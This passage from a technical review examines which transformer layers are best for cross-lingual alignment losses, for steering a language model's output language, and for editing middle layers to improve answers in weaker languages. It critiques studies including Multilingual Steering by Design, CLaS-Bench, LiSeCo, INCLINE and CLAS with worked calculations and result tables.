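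Depth has an effect in this method that it doesn't have in MUTE. A loss computed at layer 16 can only change layers 1 to 16, because later layers don't affect the hidden state there. A loss at layer 8 can change only the first eight, which still have to combine word fragments and process basic features of the text. A loss at layer 32 can change every layer, but it improved retrieval almost only at the final one. Aligning the languages there was apparently easier than reorganising the earlier layers. A loss at layer 16 improved retrieval at that layer and at several layers before it.

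Closer alignment may not be what causes the better transfer. In Qwen, slot filling in new languages improved by 1.8 points even though retrieval, averaged over layers, fell from 20.9% to 20.5%. Either the alignment loss helped in some other way, or the average missed a change that mattered. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) addresses the opposite mismatch in encoders (models that represent text but don't generate it), where training that aligns languages better doesn't necessarily improve transfer on a task.

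The method also has a drawback when outputs are long and structured. On a task where the model had to list names in a fixed data format, alignment lowered the average score in the trained languages from 83.4 to 82.4, mainly because of a drop in Chinese, though it raised the average over five new languages from 79.3 to 79.8. Liu and Niehues suspect that representing a long text as one average vector conflicts with processing its details.

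An early layer may suit a change better than a middle one if the aim is to align single words. *Targeted Lexical Injection* (2025) applies a similar loss to Lugha-Llama, a version of Llama adapted to African languages. It also starts by measuring where alignment is strongest, but it compares words, and their alignment was strongest in an early layer. The measurement should therefore use the same kind of text as the change. A layer chosen by comparing whole sentences may be too late for a change to vocabulary. If the change is to how the model handles a request, comparing words may lead to a layer that is too early.

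## Which layer suits switching the language of the output?

To switch the output language, an intervention has to single out one language and push the model towards it, whereas a change meant to hold in every language should work the same way in all of them. The layer where translations have the most similar representations is therefore not an obvious choice for switching languages. Researchers have switched the language at depths ranging from an eighth of the way through the model to the last layer.

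### Why the best-aligned layer may be a poor target

Suppose again that a hidden state is the sum of a content part and a language part. To make the model answer in Korean instead of Spanish, the intervention adds the average Korean state minus the average Spanish state. This difference is small at a well-aligned layer.

The strength α can scale up a small language difference, but the direction of a small difference is harder to estimate. If the content parts have length 10 and the language difference has length 1, averaging n unrelated sentences in each language leaves a content remainder of length about 10·√(2/n). With 50 sentences the remainder is 2, so the vector would reflect the sentences' topics more than their language. With 10,000 sentences it is only 0.14. Much of the content also cancels if the sentences are translations of each other, so more or better data can solve this problem.

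The direction must also affect the language the model writes in. A direction can separate Spanish text from Korean text by reflecting the language of the prompt, yet have little influence on the language of the answer. Patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are useful for switching the output language, because in Llama 2 7B the last token of a translation prompt represented that language from about layer 12. Later layers distinguish the languages more clearly, but intervening there leaves the model fewer layers in which to turn the change into grammatical text.

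### The balance rule

*Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes steering at a depth between these extremes. The researchers argue that a layer dominated by shared structure makes steering unspecific, while a layer dominated by language differences leaves the model unable to recover fluent text. Their rule has four steps:

1. At each layer, compute a difference-of-means vector vᵢ for each of N languages: the average hidden state for that language minus the average for all the others.
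2. Correlate every pair of vectors across their dimensions, which gives an N × N matrix C.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λ of C. The multilinguality score is f = λ_max / Σλ, and separability is 1 − f.
4. Select the layers where f crosses 0.5.

Each eigenvalue measures the variation among the rescaled vectors along one direction, so f is the share of the total variation that lies along the direction with the most. With 21 languages from FLORES-200, the rule selected layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the curve has two humps and the rule selected layers 14 and 23. The calculation needs only hidden states, so a researcher can choose a layer before training any SAE.

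### What the multilinguality score measures

Separability is one minus multilinguality (f), so the rule depends on only one measurement, and the two curves cross wherever f is 0.5. We can work out what f measures from the definitions, and it is not quite alignment.

Suppose every language has equal weight. Let mᵢ be the average state for language i and m̄ the average over all languages. Then

vᵢ = N/(N−1) · (mᵢ − m̄), so v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N = 0.

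Because the vectors cancel out, at least one eigenvalue of C is zero. The eigenvalues add up to N, since each vector has a correlation of 1 with itself. The other N − 1 eigenvalues share that total, so the largest is at least N/(N−1), and

f ≥ 1/(N−1).

(If some languages have more text than others, a weighted sum of the vectors is zero instead, and the same limit holds.) These are the values of f for some simple arrangements:

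| Arrangement of the languages' average states | f |
|---|---|
| Two languages, however similar or different | 1 |
| Three equally distinct languages | 0.5 |
| 21 equally distinct languages | 0.05 |
| 21 languages in three equally distinct groups of seven | 0.5 |
| 20 languages with the same average and one outlier | 1 |

In the last row, the outlier could be English. Its vector points one way and the other 20 point the opposite way, so every correlation is 1 or −1, and both count the same toward f. A high f therefore means that the languages differ mainly along a single axis. This might happen because they share a lot, but a sharp division between English and the other languages gives the same score. Such a division could plausibly explain the reported rise in f near layer 13 of Llama, though the score alone can't confirm it.

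The meaning of the 0.5 threshold also depends on how many languages are compared and which ones. Three equally distinct languages score exactly 0.5, while 21 score far below it, so adding or dropping languages can change which layer is selected even if the model stays the same. Eleven of the 21 languages are Romance or Germanic, which gives a lot of weight to the contrast between them and the rest. The researchers describe 0.5 as an operational definition of equal alignment and separability, not the best possible cutoff, but it isn't comparable between studies that use different sets of languages.

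The score is an incomplete measure of alignment. Correlation ignores the lengths of the vectors, so f can be the same whether the languages are far apart or have almost merged. The score also never compares a sentence with its translation.

If f is close to 1, the definitions imply that the steering vectors for all the languages lie on one line and can point in only two directions, so steering towards Hindi may have the same effect as steering towards Korean. The results for Llama-Scope, a published set of SAEs trained on mostly English data, fit this prediction. Separability in their feature space was low at every layer, and steering with them produced the intended language in at most 2.4% of translations. A very high f is therefore a good reason to avoid a layer, but the definitions give no comparable reason to avoid a layer with a very low f.

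### Steering results by layer

To test the rule, the researchers trained their own SAEs on Wikipedia text in the 21 languages. They gave the models instructions in one language to translate English sentences, and steered the output towards another. For example, the instruction might be in German and the steering vector meant to produce an Arabic translation. The experiment covered every pairing of 20 non-English languages. A smaller experiment, using five languages, did the same for summaries of 108 English news articles.

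The steering step adds αw to the SAE's features, where w is the difference-of-means vector in feature space. After decoding, it adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the push cancels:

h′ = h + αDw

Here D is the decoder's matrix. This is again the addition of a fixed vector, and the SAE affects only its direction and length.

In the table below, language accuracy is the percentage of outputs in the language of the steering vector. COMET measures translation quality, and LaSE measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference summary.

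| Model and layer | Does the rule select it? | Translation: language accuracy | Translation: COMET | Summaries: language accuracy | Summaries: LaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 6 | No | 54.2 | 39.8 | 78.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama, 13 | Yes | 58.2 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 24.9 |
| Llama, 15 | Yes | 57.0 | 73.3 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama, 19 | No | 24.1 | 68.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 |
| Llama, 25 | No | 0.1 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
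| Gemma, 6 | No | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, 14 | Yes | 54.4 | 73.6 | 48.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemma, 23 | Yes | 24.3 | 58.2 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma, 32 | No | 17.1 | 47.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma, 40 | No | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule works well for Llama translation, where layer 13 has the highest language accuracy and layer 15 the highest COMET. But layer 14, between them, is where Yang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of the model groups sentences by meaning most strongly relative to language. The results therefore support steering near the middle, but we can't tell from them whether balance is a better criterion than plain alignment.

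In Gemma, layer 14 works well and layer 23 works much worse, although *Multilingual Steering by Design* describes both as the best-performing depths. The scores fall steadily from layer 14 to layer 40, with no second peak at layer 23. The rule doesn't favor either of its two candidates, so a researcher who picked layer 23 would get fewer than half as many successful switches as with layer 14.

For summarization, the choice of layer depends heavily on the goal. In Llama, intervening on layer 6 produced the intended language most often, at 79%, but the summaries had little in common with the reference. Layer 15 had the best LaSE score but switched the language in only 30% of cases. Layers 13 and 15 are both in the selected region, yet their language accuracy differs by 36 points.

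The researchers conclude that the best depth depends on the model rather than on the particular SAE. Their comparison with Gemma-Scope, a published set of SAEs for Gemma, makes this doubtful. At layer 6, steering with Gemma-Scope switched the language in 74% of translations, while the researchers' own SAEs almost never did. Gemma-Scope also did better at layer 32 than at layer 23 in language accuracy (30% compared with 25%) and COMET (52 compared with 44). For Llama, the SAE's training data mattered less than the layer. At layer 15, SAEs trained only on English reached 61% language accuracy and a COMET of 71.6, close to the multilingual SAEs' results.

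Steering strength is another reason for caution. The researchers used a strength of 5 at every layer of Llama and 100 at every layer of Gemma. Late layers usually need stronger steering, so the failures at layers 25 and 40 may be due to weak steering rather than unsuitable depth. Only five layers were tested per model, so the best layer could also lie between two of them.

### Steering towards the language already requested

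The researchers also tried steering towards the language of the prompt, for example by adding a German vector to a German request. This is useful in practice because models sometimes slip into English or another language partway through an answer.

In Llama, the gain from reinforcing the language the model was already using grew with depth, whereas the gain from switching to a different language peaked near layers 13 to 15. The researchers' explanation is that later layers separate the languages more clearly, which helps with reinforcement, while switching also requires structure that the languages share. A simpler explanation may be enough. A model that already answers in German needs little help, so the best intervention could be the one that disturbs it least. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so an intervention of fixed strength would often disturb the model least in a late layer.

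In Gemma, by contrast, steering towards the prompt's language worked better in the earlier layers, which the researchers attribute to high separability there. Late layers are therefore not the best choice for every model, even for this easier task. The gains are also measured against the published SAEs, so part of each curve may reflect how badly those SAEs did at some layers.

### What searching over layers and strengths finds

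*CLaS-Bench* compares steering methods after a search for good settings. It scales its difference-of-means vectors to length one before multiplying them by α, so a small gap between languages doesn't weaken the steering. The neuron method in the table raises the activity of neurons anywhere in the model that respond mainly to the target language. The classifier method uses the direction that a linear classifier learned for recognising the language. The overall score combines language fidelity with answer relevance.

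| Method | Llama: layer | Llama: score | Aya: layer | Aya: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 20 | 84.5 | 4 | 83.1 |
| Language-specific neurons | – | 80.1 | – | 84.2 |
| Classifier direction | 20 | 48.6 | 4 | 15.0 |
| Difference of means in an SAE | 25 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 16 | 23.6 | 12 | 11.1 |
| Directions of highest variance | 4 | 15.1 | 12 | 7.1 |
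| Instruction in English | – | 67.7 | – | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | – | 67.3 | – | 88.9 |

(The two score columns average over the 32 languages in slightly different ways, so it is safer to compare methods within a column.)

For difference-of-means steering in Llama, the best layer is later than the one the balance rule chooses. However, early layers scored above 80 at a strength of 1, and with a suitable strength at each layer, moving from an early layer to layer 20 gained only a few points. The neuron method also performed well, which suggests that late interventions can work, since most of the neurons it changes are in layers 24 to 28.

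The best layer varied with the method, even in the same model. In one study of SAE steering in Llama, layer 25 worked best of the five layers with published SAEs, and it was also the deepest of them. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, SAE steering at layer 25 almost never produced the right language, the worst result of the five layers tested. Differences in setup evidently explain the conflict. The studies used different SAEs, scaled the vectors differently, and used different versions of the model, one instruction-tuned and one base.

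The results for Aya-Expanse-8B are a problem for any rule that selects the layers where languages are easiest to tell apart. In all four analyses, language information was concentrated in the later layers, much as in Llama, yet the search chose layer 4 for difference-of-means steering.

A plain instruction sometimes worked better than steering. In Aya, it was more reliable than any of the steering methods. In Llama, difference-of-means steering scored 97.6 for Chinese and 97.0 for Russian, but only 32.9 for Georgian and 15.6 for Maltese. An English instruction scored 80.3 for Georgian and 68.7 for Maltese. The benchmark used the same layer and steering strength for every language, so it doesn't show whether Georgian would do better at another layer.

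### Overwriting a few hundred dimensions

The method in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) replaces part of the hidden state instead of adding to it. From as few as 50 sentences, it finds the 400 dimensions whose average values differ most, either between a middle layer and the final layer or between English and the target language at the final layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is about 10% of all dimensions. During generation, it overwrites them at one layer:

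h′[i] = α · μ[i] for the 400 chosen dimensions

Here μ is the average final-layer state for the target language. The prompt is an instruction to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, so the intervention has to determine which language the model uses.

These settings come from a search over layers and intervention strengths, and the results are averages over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and here it includes only outputs in the right language.

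| Model | How the dimensions were found | Layer | Strength | Language accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Middle and final layers | 19 | 0.4 | 91.1% | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Middle and final layers | 19 | 0.4 | 96.9% | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middle and final layers | 21 | 0.4 | 93.9% | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English and target language | 27 | 0.8 | 76.8% | 10.0 |
| Aya-23-8B | Middle and final layers | 29 | 1.2 | 55.6% | 16.5 |
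| Aya-23-8B | English and target language | 27 | 0.8 | 61.7% | 17.3 |

Layer 21 looks much better than layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the two runs also differed in which dimensions they overwrote and how strongly. The researchers suspect that the layer 27 run did worse because of settings carried over from Llama 2 7B, so its result doesn't show that layer 27 is too late to switch the output language.

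The search in Llama 2 7B is more informative about depth. At most layers from the middle onwards, intervening at some strength produced the target language more than 60% of the time, although later layers needed a higher strength. Earlier interventions gave higher BLEU scores. The researchers suggest that intervening early leaves the later layers more capacity to improve the wording. These results favour the middle layers for translation quality, although later interventions can also switch the language.

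The residual stream helps explain why so many layers work. When the method inserts values from the final layer at a much earlier one, they still reach the vocabulary scores unless later layers cancel them.

Switching the language in this way can lower performance on harder tasks. Llama 2 13B scored an F1 of 68.2 on questions about an English passage when it answered in English. With the intervention, its answers in German, Spanish and Chinese scored 27.4 at best. Part of the drop comes from the task itself, because the model can no longer copy the answer from the passage.

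### Switching at the best-aligned layer

Whether the best-aligned layer can work at all is an easier question. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) deliberately intervened at such a layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The average cosine similarity between translations was 0.92 at the middle layer, compared with 0.59 at the first and 0.37 at the last.

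A sentence's language could still be identified from the middle layer. A linear classifier for 204 languages reached an F1 of 91.8 there, compared with 94.2 at the first layer and 92.5 at the last. A nearest-neighbour classifier did much worse in the middle, scoring 55.3 compared with 83.7 at the first layer and 71.7 at the last. So language had less influence on which sentences were close together in the middle layer, but some directions still separated the languages well.

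Lopo and colleagues found those directions with linear discriminant analysis, which identifies directions that separate groups while keeping each group compact. They kept 100 directions, averaged each language's hidden states along them and converted the averages back into full hidden states. The steering vector is the target language's average minus the source language's.

With α = 1, the instruction-tuned model answered English questions in the target language at least 99.5% of the time for each of the nine languages. This required changing the states of both the prompt and the generated tokens. Changing only the prompt's states lowered the rate for Chinese to 64.5%.

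The intervention also helped when the prompt named a language but the model didn't keep to it. It raised the base model's pass rate on a line-by-line language check from 20% to 85%, while giving the model five worked examples raised it to 51%.

This shows that late layers aren't the only ones that can switch the language. It doesn't show that the middle is the best place, because Lopo and colleagues chose the layer using the similarity scores. It also shows that language accuracy can be a poor measure of quality. Every answer in the Thai test was in Thai, but in a separate check of 30 answers, human judges gave them 1.10 out of 5 for naturalness. Answers to Thai prompts without the intervention scored 1.70, so the model was already poor at Thai.

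### Fine-tuning only the last layers

The best evidence for late layers comes from changing weights instead of adding vectors. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve a problem but answer in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, Qwen-3-32B often replied in English.

To locate the problem, they used the logit lens and the cosine similarity of translated prompts. Similarity was high from layer 6 to layer 55 of Qwen's 64 layers. It then began to fall, and in the logit lens, words in the target language became more probable than English ones. They took this as the depth where the output language emerges.

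They then fine-tuned only the end of each model on questions about business subjects, with worked reasoning in the question's language. A comparison of different numbers of layers led them to train the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of Bloom-7.1B. So the measurements pointed to the late layers, but a search determined the exact number. These are the results on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, with English instructions:

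| Layers trained | Qwen: right language | Qwen: right answer | Bloom: right language | Bloom: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% | 99.9% | 33.7% |
| Last one or two | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 21.1% |
| A random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

Training only the last layers corrected the output language almost as well as training all of them, and in Qwen it required training 1.5 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. However, training every layer gave more correct answers, especially in Bloom.

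The random selection is a weak comparison for deciding between middle and late layers because it doesn't test a block of middle layers. The collapse in accuracy is also suspicious, since full fine-tuning changes the randomly selected layers too, on the same data, and accuracy improves. Perhaps the training settings didn't suit the random selection.

Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers' representations of translations remained just as similar after training. For the same prompts, this was guaranteed, because those layers were frozen and later layers don't feed back into them. The result confirms that the change was confined to the late layers, but it isn't independent evidence that language control belongs there.

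The task also differs from steering towards an arbitrary language, because the model only has to learn to answer in the language of the question, such as Hindi. The last layers can learn this because information about the question's language is still available to them. A steering vector often has to override the language the prompt suggests, which may require changes in earlier layers.

### Steering at every layer

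In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layer to steer, and then for a method that doesn't require choosing a layer. They gave models the beginning of a short story in one language and steered them to write the last sentence in another. A sentence counted as a success only if a classifier identified it as the target language, its meaning was closer to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and a simple word-sequence model scored it as about as predictable as the language model's normal output in that language.

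In Llama-3.2-1B, difference-of-means steering at a single layer worked best in the final third of the model. The best strength was 1, which shifts the state by the average difference between the two languages at that layer. Because the shift scales with the language gap at each layer, this comparison between layers is fairer than one with a fixed shift. The best layers were later than those the balance rule selects, though the model was smaller and the task was different.

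Their alternative, LiSeCo, trains a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish the source language from the target. Let w·h be the classifier's score and p the probability it should assign to the target language. If the probability is below p, the method makes the smallest change that raises it to p:

h′ = h + w · [log(p/(1−p)) − w·h] / ‖w‖²

LiSeCo leaves the state unchanged if it already meets the target. This helps explain why it can work at all layers, whereas adding a fixed vector at many layers worked poorly. Each fixed vector stays in the residual stream, so adding ten can move the state much too far, while LiSeCo adjusts each change to account for the earlier ones.

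LiSeCo worked best when applied to all or most layers, with p extremely close to 1. Applied to every layer, it beat difference-of-means steering in five of eight models, even when Michaelov and colleagues used the same LiSeCo setting for every model but chose the best layer for each model's difference-of-means vector. Difference-of-means steering did better in EuroLLM-9B and Gemma-3-1B, and there was no clear difference in Qwen-3-8B. For many models, a researcher may be able to switch the output language without choosing between middle and late layers, but would have to train a classifier for every layer.

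High classifier accuracy at a layer is weak evidence that steering there will switch the output language. In EuroLLM, LiSeCo could steer from the other languages into English, but from English only into Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a classifier can separate two languages accurately along a direction that doesn't control the output. The Llama results in *CLaS-Bench* are consistent with this, since classifiers identified the language with over 99% accuracy, but steering along their directions scored only 48.6.

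## Does editing the middle layers improve answers in weaker languages?

If the middle layers represent a Bengali question and its English translation similarly, removing the differences that remain there might improve the model's answer to the Bengali question. Several groups have tried such edits, and accuracy usually rises by a few points. It is less clear whether the middle layers are the best place to edit, or whether the model reasons better afterwards.

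### Less language in the middle, more near the output

Brain research finds that people's language areas are largely inactive while they reason. Drawing on this, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When Less Language is More* that reasoning in a language model is also separable from language, and that language-specific variation in the middle layers interferes with reasoning. Their method therefore weakens the language component in those layers and strengthens it near the output, where the model needs it to answer in the right language. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the method weakens the component at layers 10–19 and strengthens it at layers 20–27.

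The method has three steps:

1. Run 7,500 maths problems through the model in English and ten machine-translated versions. At each layer, average the last token's hidden state for each language, which gives eleven vectors m.
2. Approximate each average as m ≈ a + Uγ. The vector a is the same for all languages, the columns of U are directions perpendicular to a, and γ says how far the language lies along each of them. With eleven languages, U has at most ten columns.
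3. Change the hidden states of the prompt to h′ = h − λUUᵀh, with λ between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers and between −0.4 and 0 in the upper ones.

A negative λ strengthens the language component, so λ = −0.3 makes it 30% larger.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten models, and accuracy on MGSM rose in all of them, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, which is 26 more correct answers out of 2,750. The share of answers in the question's language also rose, from 79.75% to 84.44%. Gains were often larger on XWinograd, a commonsense test, where Qwen2.5-7B improved from 68.1% to 74.0%. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the edit raised MGSM accuracy from 55.8% to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% the researchers reached by training the model on maths problems with reinforcement learning.

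How they chose λ may account for part of these gains. They searched a grid of values for the best results and don't mention using a separate set of problems for the search. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, their published code picks a different pair of values for each language. Suppose an edit changes 20 of a language's 250 answers, and each change is as likely to make a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong. The net change then has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5 answers, or 1.8 points. The best of ten independent edits like this would show an average gain of about 2.8 points, even though none of them helps. Neighbouring values of λ give similar answers, so the real bias should be smaller than 2.8 points, but most of the gains are smaller than that too.

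The results for English also look suspicious. In plots of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, the edit moved other languages towards English and barely moved English itself. Yet English accuracy on XWinograd rose from 73% to 78%.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the layer at which the edit starts. Removing language improved accuracy at most depths, and they conclude that the method doesn't need precise targeting. Depth had a greater effect on the language of the answers, which were much less often in the right language after removal in the upper layers. So their main reason for editing the middle layers is that it keeps answers in the right language. In QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, stronger removal raised accuracy in Thai by more than ten points but reduced the share of answers in Thai from 90% to below 40%.

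### What the language subspace leaves out

If the method works as Zhao and colleagues propose, U should contain most of what distinguishes a problem from its translation. *Beyond Accuracy* tests this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It estimates U both from the language averages, as Zhao and colleagues did, and from the differences between translations of the same problem.

For a problem in two languages, let v be the difference between the two hidden states. The share of v that the subspace captures is

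ρ = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

If v extends 3 units within the subspace and 4 outside it, ρ is 9/25, or 36%. The researchers averaged ρ over all problems and all 55 pairs of languages. With ten directions, it fell towards the middle of each model and rose again towards the output. These were the lowest points on MGSM:

| Model | Layer (from 0) | Relative depth | Captured, language averages | Captured, within problems |
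|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 20 | 51% | 32.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 60% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 17 | 63% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 67% | 29.7% | 35.2% |

For the two Qwen models, these depths are within about a layer of where Yang and colleagues found hidden states group most by meaning. That makes sense, because a few fixed directions can capture a constant offset between languages but not differences that vary from problem to problem. Where languages are well aligned, the offset is probably a smaller part of what separates translations. But it also means the subspace covers least in the layers where we would remove it under the hypothesis.

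The within-problem method captured more when it used more directions, rising from 48% with ten to 74% with a hundred on held-out maths problems at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B. Not all of these directions are specific to language. The ten directions of highest variance, found without language labels, captured 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM, more than the directions from the language averages did.

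The researchers then removed the subspace completely (λ = 1) and checked whether a linear classifier could still tell the eleven languages apart. The accuracy of a classifier trained on unedited states fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, compared with about 9% for guessing, but stayed at 95% in R1-Distill. Removing the high-variance directions had much the same effect, while removing random directions had none. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the edited states, its accuracy was above 99.7% in every test. So the edit had disturbed the cues that the old classifier relied on but left enough others to identify the language.

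We would expect this at the strengths Zhao and colleagues used. As long as λ is below 1, the edit only shrinks the language component, and a new classifier can compensate with larger weights.

The result of complete removal is more puzzling. Removing all ten directions found from the language averages gives the eleven languages the same average on the problems used to find those directions, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't separate groups with equal averages. But the subspace was estimated from MATH, a set of competition problems, while the classifiers were trained on MGSM. The language averages on MGSM must therefore differ along directions outside that subspace. A researcher who wants to remove language information should probably estimate the subspace from text similar to what the model will receive.

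None of this tells us whether the model uses the language information that remains. For that, the researchers had to look at its answers.

### Correct answers in the wrong language

The researchers tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, varying how they estimated the subspace, how many directions they used, and the method and strength of its removal. All versions used the same two bands of layers as Zhao and colleagues. The prompts contained eight worked examples in the question's language. Besides accuracy and language fidelity, they scored joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the question's language.

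| Edit | Accuracy | Language fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the reference strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, reference strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Of the 37 edits, the one with ten directions had the highest accuracy, but about a fifth of its answers were in the wrong language, so it makes the model worse for a user who wants an answer in Bengali. The edit with a single direction had the largest gain in joint accuracy, 1.60 points. Twelve edits beat the unedited model on accuracy, but only three did on joint accuracy. The researchers chose and tested the best edit on the same problems, so the 1.60-point gain needs to be confirmed on new ones.

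A limit of 512 tokens per answer may also have affected the accuracy scores. Without any edit, 79% of the Telugu answers and 37% of the Bengali ones reached the limit. English needs far fewer tokens for the same text, so an edit that shifts Telugu answers toward English could raise accuracy just by letting the model finish its answers.

The researchers say that their fidelity losses do not overturn the gains that Zhao and colleagues published, because the two protocols differ. *Beyond Accuracy* applies one setting to all languages, while the published code tunes each language separately to maximise

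2 × (change in accuracy) + (change in fidelity)

By this formula, the edit with ten directions would score 2 × 2.95 − 19.24 = −13.3, and the code would reject it. The edit with one direction would score 2 × 1.67 − 0.51 = 2.8. The unedited model also answered in the right language less often under one protocol (79.75%) than under the other (99.82%). Strengthening language near the output could therefore correct wrong-language answers under the first protocol, but there were almost none to correct under the second.

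### Changing the prompt instead of the hidden states

If removing language from the middle layers pushes the model towards English, a prompt that is mostly in English might do the same. *Beyond Accuracy* tests this without any edit. The maths problem stays in its original language, but the worked examples and the words that introduce the answer are in English or Chinese. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over nine other languages:

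| Model | English: accuracy | English: fidelity | English: joint | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: fidelity | Chinese: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 | −64.7 | −40.5 | +3.4 | −95.5 | −58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | +1.9 | −80.4 | −65.2 | −1.7 | −77.3 | −63.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +1.1 | −22.5 | −6.7 | +2.6 | −31.1 | −9.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +6.5 | −76.8 | −55.7 | −0.3 | −72.8 | −52.8 |

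The accuracy gains are often as large as those from editing hidden states, and the model also switches to the language of the examples. This doesn't prove that the edits work the same way, but it means that higher accuracy alone is poor evidence that an edit has made the model's reasoning independent of language.

It is easy to stop at least one model from answering in the wrong language. When GLM-Z1 was given the same English examples but told to answer in the question's language, its joint accuracy recovered from about 15% to 72%. With examples in the question's language instead, it was 70% in one run and 74% in another, so the English examples brought no clear benefit overall.

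Also giving Qwen2.5-7B the problem in English raised accuracy by 27 points, whereas no edit in *Beyond Accuracy* recovered more than 3. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different token limits and slightly different sets of languages, but removing language information from the middle layers seems to close only a small part of the accuracy gap.

### Towards English at every layer, or away from it near the end

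An earlier method, INCLINE, moves hidden states towards English at every layer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, used 500 pairs of translated sentences to find, for each layer, the matrix W that best turns the other language's states into the English ones:

minimise Σᵢ ‖W hᵢ − hᵢ(English)‖²

The intervention then changes the representation of the prompt's last token from h to h′ = h + αWh, with α tuned for each language. In BLOOMZ-7B1, a multilingual model, this raised accuracy on XStoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a short story) from 75.0% to 79.9%. Russian improved most, from 57.8% to 67.2%, and Swahili rose from 50.5%, which is about chance, to 59.7%.

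Wang and colleagues compared the effects of editing different layers on factual questions in Portuguese. The unedited model got 45.5% right. Editing any single layer left the score below 50%, while editing all of them raised it to 52.1%. Editing higher layers helped more than editing lower ones, and some edits in the middle lowered accuracy substantially. This was one task in one language, but we would expect the opposite result if the middle layers were the best place to align languages.

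One possible reason is that the last token of a prompt has a different role from the last token of an ordinary sentence. Dumas and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Llama 2, the last token of a translation prompt represents the output language before it represents the concept being translated. A matrix learned from the last tokens of news sentences may not suit the last token of a prompt.

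The best α for Chinese was negative, which moves the Chinese state away from its English estimate, so similarity to English can't fully explain why the method works. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best value depends on how closely a language is related to English.

Cross-lingual activation steering (CLAS) targets layers near the output. In *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026) ran parallel texts in 12 languages through two models and sorted the neurons inside each MLP by whether they were active for one language, several or all. They then looked for "bridge layers", which are late layers with many neurons shared by some of the languages and few that were inactive or specific to one. They excluded the final two layers as too sensitive. This left layers 24–29 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 20–25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

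The edit multiplies each shared neuron's activity by 1 − λ and each language-specific neuron's activity by 1 + α. λ is the number of language-specific neurons divided by the number of shared ones, and it is small. On the two tasks where Pokharel and colleagues discuss α in most detail, the best value was −1, which switches the language-specific neurons off.

In Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS removes language-specific activity in some of the same layers where Zhao and colleagues strengthen the language component, and both papers report gains. These results may not conflict, because in four of the five CLAS tests the model only chooses between given answers and doesn't need to write in the target language. On the fifth, where the model gives a short answer from a passage, Llama's score rose from 26.9 to 32.1. Some of that gain may reflect tidier answers, because in the German examples that Pokharel and colleagues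 print, the unedited model also had the right answer but then repeated itself or rambled, which lowers this score.

They compared three blocks of layers in Llama on XStoryCloze:

| Layers edited | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.4% |
| 0–6 | 72.6% |
| 6–16 | 75.4% |
| 24–30 (bridge layers) | 85.6% |

Editing the middle layers clearly harmed results here, but the comparison may be unfair. The middle block has eleven layers, while the others have seven. Pokharel and colleagues also don't mention tuning α separately for each block, and switching off a layer's specific neurons is a larger change in layers that have more of them.

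After the edit, hidden states in the bridge layers were generally less similar to English, even though accuracy rose. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that languages benefit from more distinct representations. They also reran INCLINE on Qwen with α = 1 for every language, and XStoryCloze accuracy fell from 78.7% to 61.1%. The original method tunes α for each language and sometimes makes it negative, so the drop mostly shows how much INCLINE depends on that tuning.

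### Moving the examples towards the question

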